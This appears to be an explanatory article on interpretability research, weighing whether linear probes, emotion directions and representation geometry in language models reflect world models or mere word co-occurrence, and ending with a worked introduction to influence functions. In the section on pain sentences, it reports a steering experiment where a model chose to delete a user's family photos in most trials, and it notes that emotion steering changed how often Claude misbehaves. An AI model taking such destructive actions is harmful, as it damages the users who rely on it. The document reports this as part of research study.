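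They also pointed out a problem with this reading. Suppose that the model has a separate feature for each country, which is 1 for places in that country and 0 for all others. A linear probe could then calculate

predicted latitude = Σ over countries (latitude of the country × feature for the country)

If the model contained only a list of which places belong to which country, a probe would put every Swedish town in the middle of Sweden. The map would then come from the coordinates used to train the probe.

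To test the country-feature explanation, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from a given country and then applied them to that country. They measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give 0.5. Leaving out the country raised the largest model's error from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes usually put an unseen country in the right direction from the centre of the data but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence against the country-feature explanation, because features for larger or smaller regions could give the same result. Leaving out a century of historical figures made almost no difference (0.115 and 0.119).

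In *muddles about models*, Marcus objected that much older methods had already recovered rough geography from text. Dallas and Austin both appear in sentences about Texas, so no language model is needed to discover that they are close together. Gurnee and Tegmark knew of such work but noted that it covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not try the older methods on their own much larger datasets.

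### What word vectors can and cannot contain

Static word vectors typically have 300 numbers per word. The vectors for "Gothenburg" and "Malmö" should be similar because both names appear near words like "Swedish". To represent a longer name or a sentence, researchers average the vectors of its words.

Word vectors are a good control because they encode co-occurrence but involve no computation over the context. "Sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit", and averaging the word vectors gives the same result for "the cup is above the table" and "the table is above the cup".

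Barenholtz looked for the words that let a probe predict location from word vectors. The vectors of eastern places tend to be closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", those of western places to the names of American universities, such as "purdue", and those of southern places to "dengue". None of these words is a coordinate, but the similarity of place names to a single word can correlate with latitude or longitude at up to 0.45. Separate theoretical work addresses why co-occurrence produces such regular geometry.

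### Word vectors on the same places and people

Barenholtz reran the probing experiments on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, using the same training and test split and the same kind of probe. With averaged word vectors from three public collections (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), R² was 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for years of death. With activations from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it was 0.87 for places and 0.78 for years of death on all the test items.

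The word vectors don't cover every name, so a fair comparison must use only the names they cover. On the 6,690 test places in GloVe's vocabulary, GloVe scored 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, and Llama 2 scored 0.88 for both. Llama 2's activations contain many more values than a word vector, but reducing them to 300 values lowered its scores only to 0.86 and 0.87.

Llama 2 clearly does better here, but that may be partly because names are ambiguous. The word "Paris" has a single vector, which mixes the French capital with the city in Texas and everyone called Paris. Barenholtz therefore also tested static entity vectors. These are as fixed as word vectors, but each represents the particular place or person described in one Wikipedia article. They are built from the words around links to that article and from the other articles it is linked with.

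The table compares the representations on the 5,984 test places and 4,707 test figures that have an entity vector.

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | R², year of death | Median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
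| Wikipedia, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia (2.8B) | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

For predicting years of death, the difference in R² between the entity vectors and Llama 2 is too small to be reliable. This is strong evidence that fixed associations are enough for a high R² on that task.

The evidence on places is more mixed. The entity vectors have a median error of 2,448 km, roughly the distance from London to Moscow, compared with 758 km for Llama 2. Pythia has about the same R² as the entity vectors but half their median error. R² gives extra weight to large errors, so Pythia is probably closer most of the time but makes more very bad predictions.

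The entity vectors also have an advantage because each one already belongs to a specific entity, such as one particular Paris, while Llama 2 has to identify the right Paris from the name. The vectors were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of the datasets. Barenholtz presents them as proof that fixed associations can support most of the decoding once the right place or person is known, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

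The comparison can't separate the effects of architecture from those of training data. GloVe was trained on 6 billion tokens and Llama 2 on about 2 trillion, so some of Llama 2's lead may come from training on more text about each place. Researchers could remove this difference by training static vectors on the full corpus of an open model such as Olmo 3 and comparing them with that model's activations.

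### The right country, but where in the country?

To find out what the extra accuracy consists of, Barenholtz used an oracle that is told each place's true country and always predicts the average coordinates of that country's places in the training data. Its R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any of the probes. An oracle given only the century in which each historical figure died scored 1.00 after rounding. An R² of 0.9 for places is therefore compatible with a model that encodes each place's country and nothing more precise, a possibility Gurnee and Tegmark had raised.

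A map should also put places in the right order within a country. Malmö is at about 56 degrees north and Kiruna at 68, but the oracle predicts the same latitude for both. Barenholtz measured this by subtracting each country's average from the predictions and from the true values, then correlating the remainders. The oracle scores 0 by construction. Llama 2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, while GloVe scored 0.06 and 0.05. On the same measure within centuries, no representation scored above 0.14.

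Llama 2's activations probably contain more information about location within a country than these numbers suggest. Almost all the variation in the data is between countries, so a probe trained to minimise total error gains little from using these weaker signals. When Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that could be predicted linearly from country membership and trained a new probe on the rest, the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 when the part predictable from the static vectors was also removed.

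This is the study's best evidence that Llama 2 has finer geographical information than static vectors do. That information still might not be a map, because a model with richer word associations could sort towns into provinces the same way it sorts them into countries.

The century oracle is weaker evidence against a timeline. The data spans nearly 2,800 years, so a model that could put everyone in the right century would already have a fairly good timeline. Llama 2's median error of 84 years shows that it often can't.

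In a harder test, Barenholtz trained the probes on places from all but one continent and then tested them on places from that continent. Every representation did worse than predicting the average of the held-out coordinates. Llama 2 scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, GloVe −0.52 and −0.89, and the entity vectors −0.03 and −0.68.

The failure of every representation when the Americas are left out of training is weak evidence against a map, and it doesn't favour word associations either. If the model had a simple set of world coordinates that a linear probe could read anywhere, the probe should have done better. But the probe's training set contained hardly any longitudes like those of the Americas, so the probe could fail even if the model had a good map in its own coordinates, because it would not have learned how to convert them.

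The language models did slightly better than the static vectors when whole periods were left out. Llama 2 scored 0.19 and Pythia 0.11, while all the static vectors tested scored below zero.

### Why a control task would miss this

The word-vector control tests whether word associations would have been enough to predict the labels, by training the probe on word vectors instead of activations. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks test for a different problem, memorisation by the probe, by keeping the activations and replacing the labels with random ones.

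If every place name were assigned random coordinates, a probe could not predict those of a name it had never seen. It would score about 0 on the test names, whether it used Llama 2's activations or GloVe's vectors. The gap between the real and random tasks would be about 0.88 for Llama 2 and 0.5 for GloVe, so both would pass this control, even though GloVe has no map beyond its word associations.

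*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes a large gap as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That is reasonable if "encodes" only means that the information can be read from the representation, but we cannot infer from the gap that the model has anything richer than word associations.

Control tasks are still useful for comparing layers. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer of ELMo than on the second, but its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels, was 5.4 points higher on the second. The first layer may have scored higher only because it makes individual words easier to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give each word the same random label, which makes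 pure memorisation the best strategy, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

### Sentences about pain

The same check applies to similar claims about inner states. For *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) wrote 200 sentences, half describing pain and half, the controls, describing something related, such as fear. One pain sentence is "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:". In each of 25 open-weight models, they subtracted the average activations for the controls from the average for the pain sentences to get a "pain direction".

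The results are given as AUC, the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher on the direction than a random control, where chance is 0.5. On sentences not used to build the direction, the language models scored 0.91 to 1.00. When Barenholtz built the direction from static word vectors, it scored 0.85 to 0.88. Every language model could distinguish pain from intense positive experiences, but the static vectors did much worse at this (0.66 to 0.71).

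Tagliabue and colleagues ran their own word-vector control for a revised version of the paper and got a similar result, 0.84 to 0.88. They then compared conversations in which the user mistreats the model with ones in which the user describes their own suffering. In the language models, mistreatment scored 1.03 standard deviations higher on the pain direction than the user's suffering did. In four sets of word vectors, the difference ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

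Mistreatment and suffering involve different events, so the researchers also rewrote some insults to target the user, for example by changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". The score fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult. An average of word vectors would hardly change, because nearly all the words are the same. This is good evidence that the activations depend on whom the insult targets as well as on the vocabulary, but much weaker evidence of anything like pain. The researchers note that a user who insults themselves may also seem to be suffering, which lowers the score for a different reason.

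They also tested the effect of adding the pain direction to a model's activations, a technique called steering. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had to choose between a button that deletes the user's family photos and poems and one that does nothing. It chose deletion in 75% of trials with the pain direction, 13% with a random direction and 0% without steering.

No word-vector baseline can address this result, because word vectors don't produce behaviour. But the result doesn't show that the direction represents pain. The steered model chose harmful buttons whether or not they promised relief. When the researchers asked which button was better and which was worse, it named the harmful one in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts.

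### Stories that never name the emotion

Anthropic researchers have reported directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), these directions generalise across many contexts, and steering with them changes the model's preferences and how often it misbehaves. The researchers found the directions using stories in which a character feels a given emotion. So that the directions would reflect the concept and not the word, they told the model writing the stories never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym.

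As with stories about grief, related vocabulary remains. One of their examples of desperation is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The word "desperate" does not appear, but words like "arrest" often occur near it in ordinary text.

Anthropic did not release the stories, so Barenholtz used a replication in which a Qwen model wrote stories under the same instruction. The replication covers 12 emotions, compared with 171 in the original. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41% to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Directions built only from the word vectors of the emotions' names were right 28% to 33% of the time.

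Barenholtz also tested word vectors on Reddit comments that people had labelled with emotions. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the average AUC by only about 0.01.

So banning the emotion's name does little to rule out a shared-vocabulary shortcut. These results don't show how much Claude's activations add beyond word vectors, because nobody has compared the two on the same stories. The Anthropic researchers also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. A comparison with averaged word vectors can't test the results from those scenarios or the steering results.

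*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that the representations influence Claude's output but finds no sign of the changes in attention, decision speed and motivation that emotions cause in animals.

### What would count as a world model

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, start from the idea behind probing: a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read some state of the world from its activations. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

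- The world model is learned if no equally simple function can read the same state directly from the input.
- It is emergent if no simple function can read the state from the output, so the task itself did not require the network to represent it.
- It is causal if the state inside the network determines some aspect of the output, so that changing one changes the other.

They say that more work is needed before Gurnee and Tegmark's finding counts as a learned world model, because word co-occurrence already contains a rough linear model of geography.

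How much of the geography Llama 2 has learned depends on what counts as its input. If the input is just the tokens of a place name, much of the geography is learned. The average of those tokens' embedding vectors, before any further processing, gave an R² of 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, compared with 0.88 for both at a later layer. But if the input includes all the text near mentions of the place in the corpus, the right comparison is with the entity vectors, and R² rises only from 0.79 to about 0.9.

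Some evidence supports the causal condition. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model that tracks release dates, and changing its activation altered the decade that the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, one of the predictions that worsened most was "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in". The model therefore uses this neuron, but zeroing it would have the same effect if it only detected European places.

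In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied locations described in text, such as "The cup is above the table". They argue that a spatial world model should have a direction for each basic relation, and that adding these directions should give the directions for combined relations. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, they compared sums such as "above" plus "left" with the direction for the combined relation, "diagonally above and left". The average similarity was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, after they reduced the activations to a few dimensions, but only 0.40 in the full activations.

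Word vectors would probably pass this test too, because a sentence about the diagonal contains both "above" and "left". Steering worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". It counted as a success if the model named the intended direction, so steering may have only made that word more likely. The result would be more convincing if moving the cup also changed the model's answer about what was between the cup and a lamp.

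The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Marcus quotes, proposed a similar test for world geography. Gurnee and Tegmark's map puts some North American cities in the Atlantic. If the model uses this map, it should misjudge the distance from one of those cities to a correctly placed one in the same way. Davis bet that it would not. That result would be evidence against the model using this particular map, although the misplaced cities could also come from errors in the probe.

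Barenholtz suggests using items whose location differs from what the surrounding words imply. For example, a story might mention an invented town called Hallby, a two-hour drive south of Winnipeg. The name sounds Swedish and Winnipeg is in Canada, so word associations would favour Sweden or Canada. A model that could use a map would put Hallby in the United States.

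## How word co-occurrence shapes circles, lines and linear relations inside models

Static word vectors predict latitude fairly well, although they are computed only from counts of nearby words. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They prove that if co-occurrence follows a simple rule, word vectors for the months form a circle and those for years form an open curve. They also find similar shapes in a language model.

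Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) had already found such circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they grouped sparse-autoencoder features that point in similar directions, and in some groups the days of the week or the months lie in order around a circle. These circles could mean that the models have learned that the calendar repeats. The shortcut explanation is that the circles only reflect which months appear near each other in text.

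### Pointwise mutual information

Raw co-occurrence counts mostly reflect how common the words are. "The" appears near "December" far more often than "ski" does, but only because "the" appears near everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the real frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance:

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the probability that two nearby words drawn at random from the corpus are i and j, and P(i) is the probability that a single word drawn at random is i.

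Suppose, using invented figures, that "December" makes up 1 in 1,000 words and "ski" 1 in 10,000. By chance, they would form 1 in 10 million pairs. If they actually form 3 in 10 million, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.10. If "August" is as common as "December" but "August" and "ski" form only 0.5 in 10 million pairs, their PMI is log 0.5, or about −0.69. A PMI of zero means that two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance.

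Karkada and colleagues use a close approximation to PMI that always stays between −2 and 2:

M(i, j) = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1), where r = P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))

For the two pairs above, it gives 1.00 and −0.67. They calculated M for every pair of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving more weight to closer ones.

The result is a table with 25,000 rows and 25,000 columns. Algorithms such as word2vec in effect compress this table. They give each word a much shorter list of numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two words' lists (found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results) is as close as possible to the table's entry for that pair of words.

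### From a symmetry to a circle

The theory assumes that, after adjusting for each month's frequency, how often two months co-occur depends only on the time between them. January and March should have the same adjusted co-occurrence as June and August, and December and January the same as January and February. This is approximately true in Wikipedia, where the values fall with the interval in much the same way from any starting month.

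A smaller table with the four seasons shows what follows from this assumption. The values are invented.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Because of the symmetry, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. Compressing the table means finding patterns of four numbers, one per season, that change only by a scaling factor when multiplied by the table. For example, multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) means taking the pattern's dot product with each row. The results are 0.9, 0, −0.9 and 0, which is the original pattern multiplied by 0.9. The pattern (0, 1, 0, −1) is also scaled by 0.9. Such patterns are called eigenvectors, and their scaling factors are called eigenvalues. Patterns with larger eigenvalues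 account for more of the table, so compression keeps the patterns with the largest ones.

With these two patterns as coordinates, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1). The seasons lie in order around a circle, although the table contains no reference to circles. Of the two remaining patterns, the alternating one (1, −1, 1, −1) has a factor of only 0.3. The constant one (1, 1, 1, 1) has a factor of 1.9, but it doesn't distinguish the seasons, and subtracting the average vector before plotting removes it.

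With twelve months, the patterns are sine and cosine waves. Each row of the table computes a weighted sum of the values around one month, with equal weights for months equally far before and after it. If the values follow a cosine wave, those at a distance δ on either side add up to

cos(θ − δ) + cos(θ + δ) = 2 cos δ × cos θ

This is the original wave with a different height, and the same holds for a sine wave. Slow waves have the largest factors because neighbouring months, which co-occur most, also have similar values on a slow wave. On a fast wave, those values partly cancel out. The slowest wave completes one cycle a year and comes in a cosine and a sine version with equal factors. Together they place month m at

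(cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)),

which traces a circle as m goes from 1 to 12.

### The smaller waves

The word vectors also contain faster waves. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the time between two months, at a rate set by a parameter σ. For a wave with n cycles per year, they derive the amplitude

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

The formula sets the length of a year to 2 and omits a scale factor that is the same for every wave. If σ = 1, co-occurrence falls by about 63% over six months, ignoring the wrap-around from one year to the next. The first three amplitudes are then as follows.

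| Cycles per year (n) | 2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²) | Amplitude a_n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 10.87 = 0.184 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2 / 40.48 = 0.049 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 2 / 89.83 = 0.022 | 0.15 |

The formula is exact only for a very large number of evenly spaced dates, so it is approximate for twelve months. The middle column is proportional to the variance along each wave, and the once-a-year wave has nearly four times the variance of the next. A plot of the two directions with the most variance therefore shows a circle. Adding a third direction bends the circle into a saddle, because the twice-a-year wave raises two opposite parts of it and lowers the two in between.

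Years do not wrap around, so their waves do not complete whole cycles and the vectors form an open, rippled curve. This explains why a linear probe can recover a date. The probe computes a weighted sum of a vector's components, and a weighted sum of slow waves can approximate a straight line, such as the year. According to the theory, the squared error of a probe that uses r components shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r. For places on a map, which vary in two dimensions, it shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√r.

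The theory helps explain why Barenholtz could decode geography from static vectors. If nearby places co-occur more often than distant ones, the largest components of their vectors will vary slowly across the map, and a probe can combine them into latitude and longitude. Karkada and colleagues found this slow variation in word vectors for the 48 contiguous US states.

### The same shapes in a language model

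They then looked for these shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The activations for the months formed a circle in the right order, and those for years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with ripples. For US states, the researchers set aside one component that mainly separated one-token names from two-token names, and the largest remaining components again varied slowly across the map.

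"May" is out of place among the word vectors because it is also a common verb. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the prompt contains only the name of the month, but in a full sentence it fades from layer to layer as the model uses the context. Gemma also processes years digit by digit, so its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are more alike than co-occurrence would predict.

The proof covers only word vectors, the match with Gemma is mostly visual, and the co-occurrence counts come from Wikipedia, a proxy for Gemma's training data. Still, it would be a strange coincidence if Gemma had the same circle and ripples for an unrelated reason. Co-occurrence is the best available explanation for the overall shape, though only training a language model on altered text could confirm it.

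### Removing every pair of months

Karkada and colleagues tested this explanation on the word vectors by removing the co-occurrences between months to see whether the circle would disappear. They set M to zero for every pair of months, as if months appeared together no more often than chance, and compressed the table again into vectors of 1,000 numbers each.

The months still formed a circle in the correct order. The dot products between months were even close to the co-occurrence values that the researchers had erased.

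The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears near "December" more than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. January and December share many of these nearby words, so they get similar vectors even if they never appear together. The researchers erased 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Each vector has 1,000 numbers, which leaves room only for the strongest patterns in the table, and the season affects a great many words. With enough numbers per vector, the dot products could have reproduced the erased entries' zeros. In their mathematical model, the factor for the seasonal pattern grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the number of erased entries stays the same.

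Very few of these words are needed to recover the circle. The researchers still recovered it from a table of only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

Filtering out direct co-occurrence does not remove a distributional signal, because two names that never share a document can still be associated through other words that appear with each of them. This limits corpus filters such as the one Yang and colleagues used for their two-step questions. An experimenter who deleted every sentence containing two months and retrained a language model would probably still find the circle, and could wrongly conclude that co-occurrence did not contribute to it.

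Filters of this kind are still worth using. The month circle is unusual in how many words support it, because the use of thousands of words varies smoothly with the season. An arbitrary fact, such as who hosted the Olympics in the year an actor was born, is unlikely to have so many indirect traces in the text. A sensible check is to train static word vectors on the filtered text and see whether they can still predict the property. If they can, the filter has left the signal in.

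### How often a fact must appear before it becomes linear

Months and years lie on shapes that a few components describe. Facts such as which instrument a musician plays can have a different kind of simple structure, in which one linear formula takes the model from any musician to the right instrument. Merullo and colleagues studied when such formulas, called linear relational embeddings, appear during training. They fit one for each relation as follows:

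1. Take eight examples of the relation, such as Miles Davis and the trumpet, and write a prompt for each that ends just before the answer. Each prompt also contains a few solved examples.
2. Record s, the activation for the subject's name in a middle layer, and o, the activation in the last layer from which the model predicts the answer.
3. Calculate how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly. Averaging these slopes over the eight examples gives a matrix W, and averaging o − Ws, with each example's own slopes in place of W, gives an offset b.
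4. Multiply W by a constant, since the averaged slopes are usually too small.

The formula o ≈ Ws + b then replaces everything the model does between the two points. Merullo and colleagues score the formula on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of subjects for which the formula and the model predict the same token. Causality is the share of cases in which using the formula to edit s switches the model to a chosen answer, such as guitar for Miles Davis's instrument. They rely mainly on causality because a barely trained model that gives nearly every subject the same answer can get a high faithfulness score.

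Across 24 factual relations, causality correlated strongly (0.82) with the average number of times a relation's subjects and objects appeared in the same training sequence. It correlated less with how often the subjects appeared (0.66) or how often the objects appeared (0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. This threshold was highest for the smallest model, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

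Batch Search counts for earlier OLMo checkpoints showed that the stage of training hardly mattered. Relations that were frequent enough already had a good linear formula after 41 billion tokens, 2% of the way through OLMo-7B's training. Exposure to a relation therefore seems to matter more than the model's general ability.

These thresholds don't prove that the formulas contain only word association. Merullo and colleagues use co-occurrence as a proxy for how often the text states a fact, and a model that learns facts properly also needs to encounter them. The number of times "Miles Davis" and "trumpet" appear together also doesn't specify how the two are related. "Miles Davis" co-occurs with "jazz" too, but the formula has to give the instrument.

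A model can also get a fact right without a linear formula for it. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality for that relation was only 44%. The stars had appeared with their constellations only about 21 times on average, so the model seems to have learned these facts from little text and to produce them in a way that a single linear formula does not capture.

Merullo and colleagues use the same link to estimate term frequencies without a corpus. They tested this by fitting their statistical model to OLMo's scores and applying it to GPT-J. For single objects, 65% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% when the statistical model used GPT-J's confidence and accuracy instead, and 31% for always guessing the average.

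Some estimates were far off. For example, "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 5,826 when the researchers measured the formula on Prince William and 131 when they measured it on Prince Harry. The method did worst on counts of subject-object pairs, which a test of a shortcut would need. For those counts, it was barely better than guessing the average.

### Hierarchies of concepts

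Co-occurrence can also account for structures that look more like logic. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) applied the same theory to nested categories, such as owls within birds and birds within animals. They took the categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a tree, and found that words co-occur less the further apart they are in the tree.

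From this they derived the order of the word vectors' components. The first mainly reflects how general a word is, the next should separate the largest branches, such as plants and animals, and later ones should make finer distinctions, such as birds from fish. They confirmed this in word2vec-style vectors for many small trees of 15 words. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token, showed the same pattern. The match was imperfect but clearly better than with shuffled words.

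Earlier researchers had proposed that models develop this geometry because it is useful. If the direction that distinguishes birds from other animals is perpendicular to the direction for animals in general, a model can switch from a bird to a fish without changing how strongly it represents an animal. Nava and Wyart showed that vectors built only from their fitted co-occurrence rule also have nearly perpendicular directions, so finding such directions in a language model is poor evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

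They go further and conclude that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their results show that co-occurrence is enough to produce the pattern in word vectors. They did not test whether usefulness also helped produce it in a trained language model.

### Origin and use

A structure's origin is whatever in training caused it to form, and its use is what the rest of the model does with it. If co-occurrence explains why the month circle formed, the circle's existence is no longer evidence that the model reasons about the calendar. The model may still use the circle, but only experiments on its computation can show whether it does.

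GPT-2 has the circle but apparently can't do calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". It got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, when random guessing would get about 7 and 12. If the circle comes from co-occurrence, one would expect it to form even in a model that lacks this ability.

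Larger models do use the circle. On the same questions, Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the name of the day or month to another day or month's position on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The circle thus carries enough information for these models to identify the day or month in the question.

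*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. The model does not get the answer by moving half a turn around the circle.

The clearest evidence comes from transferring activations between prompts. The researchers took the part of the activation that carries the result for "six months after August" and inserted it into an addition problem. In over 60% of such transfers from month questions, the model answered with the expected sum (14 in this example) or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. The reverse transfer also worked. When the researchers inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February".

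The model's errors fit this account too. It answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum was greater and the answer wrapped around into another year. If the model moved around a circle, going from December to January should be no harder than going from June to July. On many of the questions it got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, the model computed the right sum (30) but failed to convert it into a month.

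The model adds partly by using circles that represent numbers. One has a period of 10, so 4, 14 and 24 share a position on it, and others have periods such as 2 and 5. None of the main circles has a period of 12. The same 28 neurons in one layer do most of the computation for ordinary sums and for sums involving months, weekdays and hours. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

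The two studies are compatible, even though they used slightly different models. Moving a month to a new place on the circle changes the month the model reads, and so the number it adds. Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find a month circle at the position where the model produces its answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. The model seems to use the circle to represent months, but not to calculate with them. Feucht and colleagues could tell rotation from addition because the two predict different errors and different results when activations are moved between tasks.

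In another case, the model does calculate with the curved structure itself. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it has to keep track of the current line's length. Its activations for line lengths from 1 to 150 characters lie along a rippled curve that spans only about six dimensions.

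Certain attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the width of earlier lines. The two curves then line up when the current line is slightly shorter than the limit, which signals that the end of the line is near. The model compares the remaining space with the length of the word it predicts next. Removing the six dimensions harmed the model's predictions mainly where a line break came next. Substituting a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

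The curve has the same kind of ripples as the one for years, but word co-occurrence can't supply the count, because a word's static vector is the same wherever the word falls on a line. Gurnee and colleagues show that ripples appear whenever many ordered values have to fit into a few dimensions with neighbouring values close together. We therefore can't reliably infer a structure's origin from its shape.

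The training text still explains why the model learned to count. Source code, email archives and court rulings often have a fixed line width. This is a surface statistic, but the model learned a real mechanism to predict it, counting characters and comparing the total with a limit.

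## Influence functions: estimating which training documents mattered

Searching a training corpus can show that it contains a pattern, but not which documents shaped a particular answer. For the Lindgren prompt, we want to know whether the documents that most affected the answer "Sweden" were about Lindgren herself or about other people with Swedish-sounding names.

The direct test would be to leave out one document, retrain the model and measure how the probability of "Sweden" changes, then repeat this for every other document. For a large model, this would take too much compute. Influence functions instead use calculus to estimate the results from a single trained model.

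### What happens when one example counts for less

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The effect of reweighting one example depends on the slope and curvature of this loss.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the best fit, every slope of the total loss is zero, since otherwise a small change to some parameter would reduce the loss.

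The Hessian is a table that describes the curvature of the loss. It has a row and a column for every parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss's slope along the row's parameter changes as the column's parameter increases. In a model with one parameter, the Hessian is a single number, which is large if the loss forms a steep valley and small if the valley is flat. In a flat valley, a small change in the loss's slope moves the lowest point a long way.

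Now give one training example a little extra weight, ε. If g is the gradient of that example's loss, the total gradient at the old fit is no longer zero but ε × g. The parameters have to move by some amount Δ that cancels it. For a small move, the gradient changes by H × Δ, where H is the Hessian of the total loss, so

H × Δ + ε × g ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε × H⁻¹ × g

Removing the example means setting ε to −1, so the parameters should move by about H⁻¹ × g.

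A model with one parameter shows how good this estimate is. Fit ŷ = θx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3), with a loss of ½(θx − y)² for each point, and then estimate the effect of removing (1, 3):

1. The best fit is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², or 8/6 = 1.333.
2. The gradient of the third point's loss is (θx − y) × x = 1.333 − 3 = −1.667.
3. The Hessian is the sum of x², which is 6.
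4. The estimated new fit is 1.333 − 1.667/6 = 1.056.

Refitting the model to the two remaining points gives exactly 1.0. The estimate has the right direction but is only five-sixths the size of the actual change, because it divides by the original curvature of 6. The third point contributed 1 of those 6 units, so removing it leaves a curvature of 5, and dividing by 5 gives 1.0. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses the curvature of the edited data in this way. The correction is exact here because the curvature of a squared error doesn't depend on θ. In a neural network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so some error would remain.

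The error grows with the size of the change. If the third point has weight w, the exact fit follows the curve (5 + 3w)/(5 + w), while the influence estimate follows the curve's tangent at w = 1.

| Weight of the third point | Exact fit | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 0.9 | 1.305 | 1.306 |
| 0.5 | 1.182 | 1.194 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.056 |

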